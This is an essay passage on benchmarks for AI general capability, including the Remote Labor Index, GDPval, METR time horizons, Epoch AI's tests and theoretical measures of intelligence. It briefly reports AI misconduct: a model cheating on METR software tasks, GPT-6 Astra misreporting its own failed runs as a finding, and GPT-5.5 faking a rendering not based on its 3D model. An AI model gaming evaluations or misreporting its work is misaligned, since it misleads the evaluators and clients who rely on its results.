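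## Batteries drawn from paid work

Testers can also build a capability battery without a theory of the mind, by sampling the work people are paid to do on computers. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard a client would accept. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent.

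### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Machines would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction they did acceptably. His lecture slides list candidate jobs including convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

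People use their general intelligence to earn a living, so machines that can't do most human jobs have not reached human-level intelligence. Doing most jobs might not show that they had reached it, because engineers might build a separate special-purpose machine for each job. Nilsson therefore argued for a single general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of them.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI research institute MIRI, rates this test as harder than Goertzel's, which requires a robot to earn a university degree. That seems right, since a student has to master only one subject, while few people could do even the six jobs above well.

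Recent batteries test only computer work, which leaves out jobs such as cleaner and roofer's helper. They also test single tasks or projects, whereas Nilsson had whole jobs in mind.

### Where the freelance projects came from

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They judged 43 suitable, recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the final 240 projects came from these samples. The rest are rarer kinds of digital work that the researchers commissioned or found online. They keep 230 of the 240 projects secret.

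Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The freelancer spent 60 hours on this project. Another brief asks for an arrangement of a well-known song for particular instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

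The researchers excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the programming behind a website. They left out tutoring because it requires talking to the client, and project management because it requires a team.

This filtering left 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues call the result "highly representative" of remote knowledge work, which seems overstated. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the filtering skewed the index towards multimedia, because judges need something to look at or listen to.

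### How judges compare the deliverables

Three people independently examine the brief, the professional's deliverable and the AI system's deliverable. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the system's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

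Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. An overall judgement catches this, but it depends on the judges' taste.

They report that judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Almost everything failed in 2025, and two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree at a rate of

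0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

At an acceptance rate of 41.3 per cent, judges deciding at random would agree only about 52 per cent of the time, so an agreement figure for the newest models would be much more informative. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the AI deliverables became more complex.

In 2025, judges found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted files in 17.6 per cent. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Most of the successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data graphics.

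The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Manus, the best agent in the original paper, completed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991. If projects had been weighted by price, Manus would have scored 1.2 per cent, about half its official 2.5 per cent.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

In the table below, the scores up to July 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the three November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

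| System | Reported by | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The testing conditions also improved over this period. According to Brand and Burnham, in the first round, models that ran in the testers' own software had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

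Better test conditions probably account for only a small part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4 per cent after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 under similar conditions, although Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project and GPT-5.5's was $50.

If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project, its 15.8% success rate would have put the cost of each acceptable deliverable at roughly $950 (150/0.158), more than the average professional charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. The client would also have to pay someone to tell the good deliverables from the bad ones.

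### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a battery built by OpenAI. The company took the nine sectors that contribute most to United States gross domestic product and selected 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The battery has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and 220 of them are public.

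In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a price list while following international health standards. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch in autumn 2025, scored 47 per cent. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, made up of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. A model that was as good as the professionals and tied with them 14 per cent of the time would win half of the remaining comparisons and score 57 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro's score therefore means that it was already beating the professionals on these tasks, not that it was three quarters of the way to human level.

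That same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference from GDPval is the kind of output required. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which suit language models much better than 3D models and animations do. Windfall Trust attributes the difference partly to the briefs, which it describes as detailed in GDPval and underspecified in the index, but Brand and Burnham found that both provide all the information needed. Project length doesn't explain the difference well either, because the Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the index did not fall as the human working time rose.

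Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that AI will have most of its effect in a few fields where customers can justify paying for the best models, so their battery covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance and omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the business effects of leading models, but it lacks the breadth that a test of general intelligence needs.

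### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

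where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person 15 minutes and a 20 per cent chance on one that takes four hours. The horizon refers to how long people take and not to how long the model runs, which may be far shorter.

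When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

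A horizon has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate as a percentage does, although METR needs ever longer tasks to measure it. Undetected cheating also makes a model's horizon too long. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

The measure also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. This holds for software, but when the Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Success did not fall through 50 per cent at any length, so there was no meaningful horizon. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down a piece of music by ear, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore describes progress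 in software and similar fields, and testers cannot assume that it applies to paid work in general.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

On a much smaller scale, Epoch AI asked whether AI could do the work of its own employees, starting with one researcher, Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho describes giving tasks he did regularly to the best AI agents available in early 2026, which failed all of them.

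*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context and use the same tools as staff. Epoch marks the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent means it would be happy to hand the task over.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned every deliverable if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35 per cent may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

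*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach contractor level when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

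These tests are closer to real employment than the Remote Labor Index, because the graders know what the work is for. But they cover only one small research organisation, Epoch, whose staff may be strict when they grade models on work from their own jobs. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the score will understate how much of the staff's work AI has taken over.

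### Useful work from narrow tools

A system can do valuable work without being generally intelligent. Electronic calculators, for example, took over the entire occupation of office workers who did arithmetic by hand. Mazeika and colleagues use this case to argue that AI is different. The workers calculators replaced could learn jobs that calculators couldn't do, but a system that could do all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs too.

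The argument is plausible for all remote work but weaker for 240 projects. A system trained heavily on 3D modelling, video editing and the other categories in the index might do well without being able to learn a new occupation. Keeping the projects secret doesn't prevent this, because Upwork's categories are public and examples of such work are easy to buy. Practice puzzles caused the same problem for ARC-AGI.

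The system under test may also be a collection of tools. In the early rounds of the index, some agents used Google's Veo to generate video, so their work shared Veo's difficulty with producing legible text. Someone testing for a single general intelligence might object to this use of several programs, even though a client buying an advertisement would not.

### Knowledge, practice and intelligence together

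Success at paid work depends on experience as well as intelligence. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. A brilliant lawyer who had never used 3D modelling software would fail to design a ring for a jeweller's client, but her failure would be very little evidence about her intelligence. In psychologists' terms, these batteries cannot separate crystallised intelligence from fluid intelligence.

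This makes a low score especially hard to interpret. A different specialist set the human standard for each project, and no one person has attempted the whole index. Most adults would probably score close to zero because they have none of the relevant professional skills, and a professional animator might complete only the projects in one or two categories. Manus, which scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, may therefore have outscored the average adult. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they compare AI with the remote economy, which combines many people's specialisms, rather than with an individual.

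High scores are ambiguous too. Fable 5.2 may have designed better objects because it reasons better about space, or because Anthropic trained it on more design work. The customer gets the same object either way, but only better reasoning would probably help with unfamiliar work.

### Tasks are not jobs

Each task in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval starts with one brief and ends with one delivery. An employee would ask what the client really wanted, show a draft and revise it after a complaint. Brand and Burnham therefore think a perfect score would show that workers could delegate much more to AI, but not that AI could replace them. They compare this with programming, where people now spend more of their time planning and checking.

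APEX-Agents is a battery of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, designed to reproduce some of the disorder of an office. The agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and unfinished work for other clients. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30 per cent on it in February 2026. Professionals need only about two hours for a typical task, so the length of a task alone does not capture how difficult office work is for an agent.

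Definitions of AGI can have the same gap. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

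### The cost of judging

Judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per project on the Remote Labor Index. With three judges for each of 240 projects, testing one system takes about 137 hours of skilled work. Judges may also miss faults that a client would discover later, because they spend about 11 minutes inspecting work that took a professional 29 hours. Brand and Burnham have a similar concern about both the index and GDPval, since neither explains in detail how it gets judges to think like a paying customer and look beyond surface quality.

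The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent, then used it on newer models. The agent passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges had passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. It ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human judges did, so it could track relative progress, but its pass rates for the newer models were far too high.

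In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on it. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

### The case for using work anyway

Defenders can reply that most people outside the field understand general capability as the ability to do work. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think. An employer, a government or a worker worried about losing their job has little reason to care whether a system has fluid intelligence in a psychologist's sense. OpenAI's definition of AGI also refers to economically valuable work.

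Testing systems on paid work also has a scientific advantage, because a real project can require abilities that the designers of a cognitive battery forgot to include. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns about the problems with giving machines tests designed for people. Judging the finished work avoids much of this trouble because the judges don't need a theory of how the system produced it.

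Davis also observes that a new technology often transforms a process instead of copying how people did it. A washing machine, for example, does not rub shirts on a board. AI may create a lot of value without matching any freelancer's deliverable, and a battery built from today's projects would not measure that value.

The reply succeeds if the question is how much work AI can take over. But success on these batteries is stronger evidence for general intelligence than failure is against it. If one system succeeded at animation, accounting and legal research, that would be hard to explain without broad ability, but a system could fail simply because it lacked training that most people also lack. A test closer to Nilsson's idea would put the system in a job its developers had not prepared it for, give it the instruction that a new employee gets, and record how long it took to become good enough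 to keep the job.

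## Deciding which tasks count as general intelligence

The designers of these tests had to choose tasks, and their choices affect which systems do well. A battery of freelance projects favours a system trained on design work, and a set of coloured grids favours one that reads grids accurately. Including every possible task would not solve the problem, because a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem shows that all systems would get the same score if every task counted equally.

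### Why counting every task equally gives no ranking

Suppose two systems each see the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and have to guess the third. One always repeats the second digit, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| First two digits | Possible strings | "Repeat" is right on | "Opposite" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
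| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each system gets four of the eight strings right. Any other system would too, because every opening has two possible endings and a guess can match only one. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of the theorem in 1997, for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Their version states that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each.

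A tester who uses only some of the strings can produce almost any ranking. On 000, 011, 100 and 111 alone, the first system scores 100 per cent and the second scores zero. A more reasonable tester might give regular strings extra weight by counting 000 and 111 three times each. The first system would then get 8 points out of 12 and the second would get 4. That ranking is useful if regular strings are more common in the situations the systems will face, which the tester has to assume or demonstrate.

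In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that no system could meet a definition of AGI covering every computable task. They also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves practically none for each. This separate argument is weaker because tasks can share a method. For example, a child who learns long addition can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without studying each pair.

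### Every computable environment, weighted by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included every computable task but weighted them unequally. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives a system's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

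Their formula adds up a system's results over all environments:

```
Υ(π) = Σ[μ ∈ E]  2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)
```

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the system π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V(μ, π) is the system's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

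Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because chess is a complicated environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest pattern in any other environment. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, would score higher.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply here because it assumes that all environments have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify their unequal weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a test should reward it on average, which means giving simple environments more weight.

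*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights do have odd consequences. Suppose that describing a hospital ward takes only 1,000 bits, which is surely too few. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. A system that learned to run every hospital ward in the world would raise its score less through those wards than by getting slightly better at guessing coin flips. Legg and Hutter could reply that such a system would have abilities that also raised its score in many other environments. That is probably true, but then running the wards would indicate a high score while contributing almost nothing to it directly.

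The measure may not work as a test of human-level ability either. Legg and Hutter did not know whether people would score well on it, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. They thought some machine-learning programs might compare well with people.

### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate Υ. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these never stop running, and no general method can identify which ones. The tester would also need results from infinitely many environments.

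Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that includes running time, such as one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

Kt = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. A tester can calculate this because a program that runs for too long can't be the simplest, so the tester can stop running it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids the calculation by generating programs at random. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments automatically get more weight.

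José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who argued that IQ tests were not for machines, had already proposed a practical version called the anytime universal intelligence test in 2010. As AGI Society describes it, software generates the interactive environments, and the test can assess systems of very different speeds and abilities. It starts with simple environments and moves to harder ones when the system succeeds. The tester can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

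Tests that weight environments by description length don't need a human list of important tasks, but testers still have to choose a programming language for the descriptions. Changing the language can make an environment's description longer or shorter, and a difference of 10 bits changes its weight about a thousandfold. Small random environments also don't represent work in a kitchen or a law office well. In practice, a test made of them is another IQ-style test, which measures how well a system learns abstract patterns and uses the result to stand for all its other abilities.

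### Limiting the range to what people can learn

Chollet avoids the problem of infinite tasks by limiting his definition to the range of things people can learn. The purpose of a test is then to compare how efficiently machines and people learn the same things. But the human range is still far too large to test in full, so a designer has to choose a sample. Chollet chose grid puzzles that require only core knowledge.

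Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to describe a human range of abilities as general. This objection is mostly about the word "general", which seldom means "unlimited" in everyday use. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform brain surgery. Their stronger objection is that a test limited to what people can do gives a system no credit for useful things people can't do, such as predicting the shapes of proteins as accurately as AlphaFold.

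Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He had made a similar argument on a podcast in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. One of his examples is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good only by human standards.

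Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

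Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They are right that the share is tiny. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on them, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and the only way to learn one is to memorise practically all its answers. Any other system would face the same difficulty, so the small share doesn't show that people are unusually specialised.

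Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't settle the matter either. A program that tried every possible rule in turn could also learn a great deal given unlimited time, and Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that such success might need very little intelligence. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is better evidence of human generality, because people invented the game with ordinary brains in limited time.

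Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any human task and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure how quickly a system learns. To keep the range finite, they exclude useless tasks, but they leave it to others to decide what makes a task useful. A tester would still have to decide that before choosing any tasks.

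### Lists from psychology and a list made by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from CHC theory. Because psychologists developed the theory to describe people, using it makes it harder to choose tasks that favor or disadvantage a particular AI system. Burnell and colleagues use a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Patient studies can reveal divisions between abilities that correlations between healthy people's scores might miss. If an injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two must be at least partly separate.

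But Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI. They also note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose by hand. Marcus is a scientist and a prominent critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

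| Human standard | Tasks, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging and accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert |
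| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. This is persuasive because it would be hard to prepare one narrow program for comedy, law and physics. To prevent developers from just combining specialist systems, the rules forbid using ten completely separate systems for the tasks. They allow some tailoring, with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

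This condition matters for judging recent results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof, and the less capable GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the internal model's proof. One formalised proof also would not complete the last task on the list, which requires success with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

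The threshold is very high for a test of human-level intelligence. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would pass only six of the ten tasks and would still need two from the last group. One reader objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks were closer to superintelligence. Marcus also co-wrote the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, which defines AGI without requiring any prizewinning work. A system could therefore score 100 per cent on that battery and fail the ten-task test. The ten-task test also might not exclude a system that forgot every conversation by the next day.

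### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly instead of searching for an underlying intelligence or relying on a fixed list of tasks.

Besides a system's average performance, they look at how its successes are spread over easy and hard tasks:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality Γ = 1/S

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the system's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. A small spread S gives a high generality Γ.

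Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty. System A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 per cent. If we replace the integral with a sum over the ten levels, A has a spread of about 3.2 and a generality of 0.32, and B has a spread of about 6.4 and a generality of 0.16. This order seems right, because A is dependable up to a certain difficulty, while B sometimes fails at easy tasks.

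However, a perfect system that solves all ten levels has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11, lower than either A or B. A system that solves only the easiest level has no spread, so its generality is infinite. The number can therefore help compare systems with the same average, but it can't be used to rank systems in general.

The proposal also needs a scale of difficulty, and testers still have to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse, representative sample that testers can update, which is more flexible than a fixed list.

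*The Geometry of Benchmarks* suggests a way to make the sample smaller. It treats tests as points in a space and assumes that a system's scores change gradually from one point to the next, so a few well-spaced tests can cover a whole region. For example, if scores change by at most 20 points per unit of distance, a test half a unit away from one already given can differ by at most 10 points. But the distances are hard to know in advance. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 look like close neighbours, yet o3 did well on the first and very badly on the second. The paper measures distance by how scores are distributed, which might separate these two tests correctly, but only after someone had run both.

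### Five borderline abilities

Two batteries that both draw on research about human cognition can treat the same ability quite differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control and touch | Left out | Motor control is on the list; touch gets only a mention |
| Reaction speed | 2 points out of 100 | Measured separately from the ten faculties |
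| Musical judgement | 1 point, plus 1 for rhythm | Pitch and rhythm count as part of hearing |
| Factual knowledge | A whole domain, worth 10 points | Part of memory |
| Social skill | Divided among several domains | A faculty of its own |

Reaction speed matters in some work. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it. But setting a time limit on tasks that need speed seems more sensible than awarding points for speed itself, since nobody benefits if a system defines a word in a hundredth of a second rather than a tenth.

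Musical judgement is on Hendrycks's list because CHC theory includes it as part of hearing. Some otherwise capable adults can't tell which of two notes is higher, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The item is worth only 1 point, so it barely distorts the overall score, but a system would need that point to reach 100 per cent and qualify as an AGI.

Deciding whether to count factual knowledge is harder. A doctor needs many facts, but a library contains far more and isn't intelligent, as Legg and Hutter observed. They also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, even though the adult can do more now. A test of what a system can already do should include knowledge, while a test of how well it learns should require as little knowledge as possible. Capability batteries and ARC-AGI differ largely because they serve these different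 purposes.

Social skill can be tested in parts or as a whole. Hendrycks's group tests recognition of facial expressions under vision, understanding of other people's feelings under common sense, and theory of mind under reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a combination of several faculties and test it as a whole, which gives it much more prominence. Testing it as a whole could also identify a system that recognises an angry face and can explain why the person is angry, but still gives a tactless reply.

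### Why most batteries leave out physical tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. A person paralysed in an accident keeps their general intelligence, so it seems unfair to fail an AI system for having no hands. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks from their bet for more practical reasons. They did not want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Physical tests are also slow and expensive, since it is harder to run a thousand robots than a thousand copies of a program.

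The exclusion removes tasks that are especially hard for machines. According to Moravec's paradox, it is easier to build a computer that matches people at chess than one that matches them at walking around a room. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine makes a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It has to find the mugs, work out how to use the coffee maker and adapt if there is no milk. These steps require perception, planning and learning as well as dexterity.

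Written and visual questions can test some of what physical tasks require. Hendrycks and colleagues include one about the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. But a correct answer doesn't show that a system could close an overfull suitcase, where a person feels the zip catch and presses down on the lid. A system could also get full marks on a battery without physical tasks and still not meet earlier standards for AGI. Gubrud's 1997 definition included running a mine, and Nilsson's employment test included cleaning houses.

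Testers could deal with the fairness problem by having a person operate the same robot by remote control, using only its cameras and other sensors. If the person can make the coffee and the AI system can't, the robot's hardware is not the cause of the failure. If neither can, the failure is not good evidence about the AI system's intelligence.

AGI Society lists existing work on physical tasks, including general-purpose robotics projects and comparisons of Waymo's self-driving cars with human drivers. Driving is only one skill, but these comparisons show that testers can set a human baseline for a physical task.

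### When the standard moves with the technology

Many designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend including some of these in every assessment, and ARC Prize relies mainly on them. Such tasks are good for revealing missing abilities. For example, the memory tests in Hendrycks's battery exposed a serious weakness in GPT-5 that its mathematics scores did not reveal.

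When designers choose tasks because AI systems fail them, the first scores will be low however capable the systems are. Suppose a system matches people on 95 of 100 tasks, and a designer builds a benchmark from the other five. The system scores zero. A year later, its developers have fixed all five failures, but the designer finds five new ones among tasks nobody had thought of before. The system scores zero again, although it has improved. For the same reason, the best systems' scores of under 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 was released are weak evidence of how far they were from general intelligence.

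The time AI systems take to do well on a test may be more informative than their first scores. They took more than five years to pass 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a little over a year on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. If designers find it increasingly hard to write a test that stays difficult for AI systems, the remaining gaps in those systems' abilities are probably shrinking. This evidence is imperfect because developers now focus much more on these benchmarks than they did in 2019.

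Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI has become a constantly moving goalpost. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would not need to change with technology, but they accepted that practical tests would need improving. They compared intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern. The sensible response would be to improve the tests without changing the definition of randomness.

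By the same reasoning, it was fair to replace ARC-AGI-1 after brute-force programs solved many of its puzzles, because those programs clearly lacked the ability the puzzles were supposed to measure. Replacing a test is harder to justify if the only complaint is that an AI system passed it. Marcus and Brundage reduced the temptation to do this by publishing their tasks, the pass mark and the deadline three years in advance. Even so, they later clarified the standard for obituaries and made the mathematics task easier.

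Selecting tasks in this way also makes the comparison one-sided. Designers rarely add tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying two 50-digit numbers without paper or reading a thousand pages in a minute. A battery of only such tasks would rank almost every person below a cheap computer, and people would reasonably object that the designers had chosen tasks because people fail them.

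## Whether the different tests agree about the same systems

On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X, referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Astra's results differ widely across several tests. It scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in its best run, but completed only about 21 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

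### The claims and the replies

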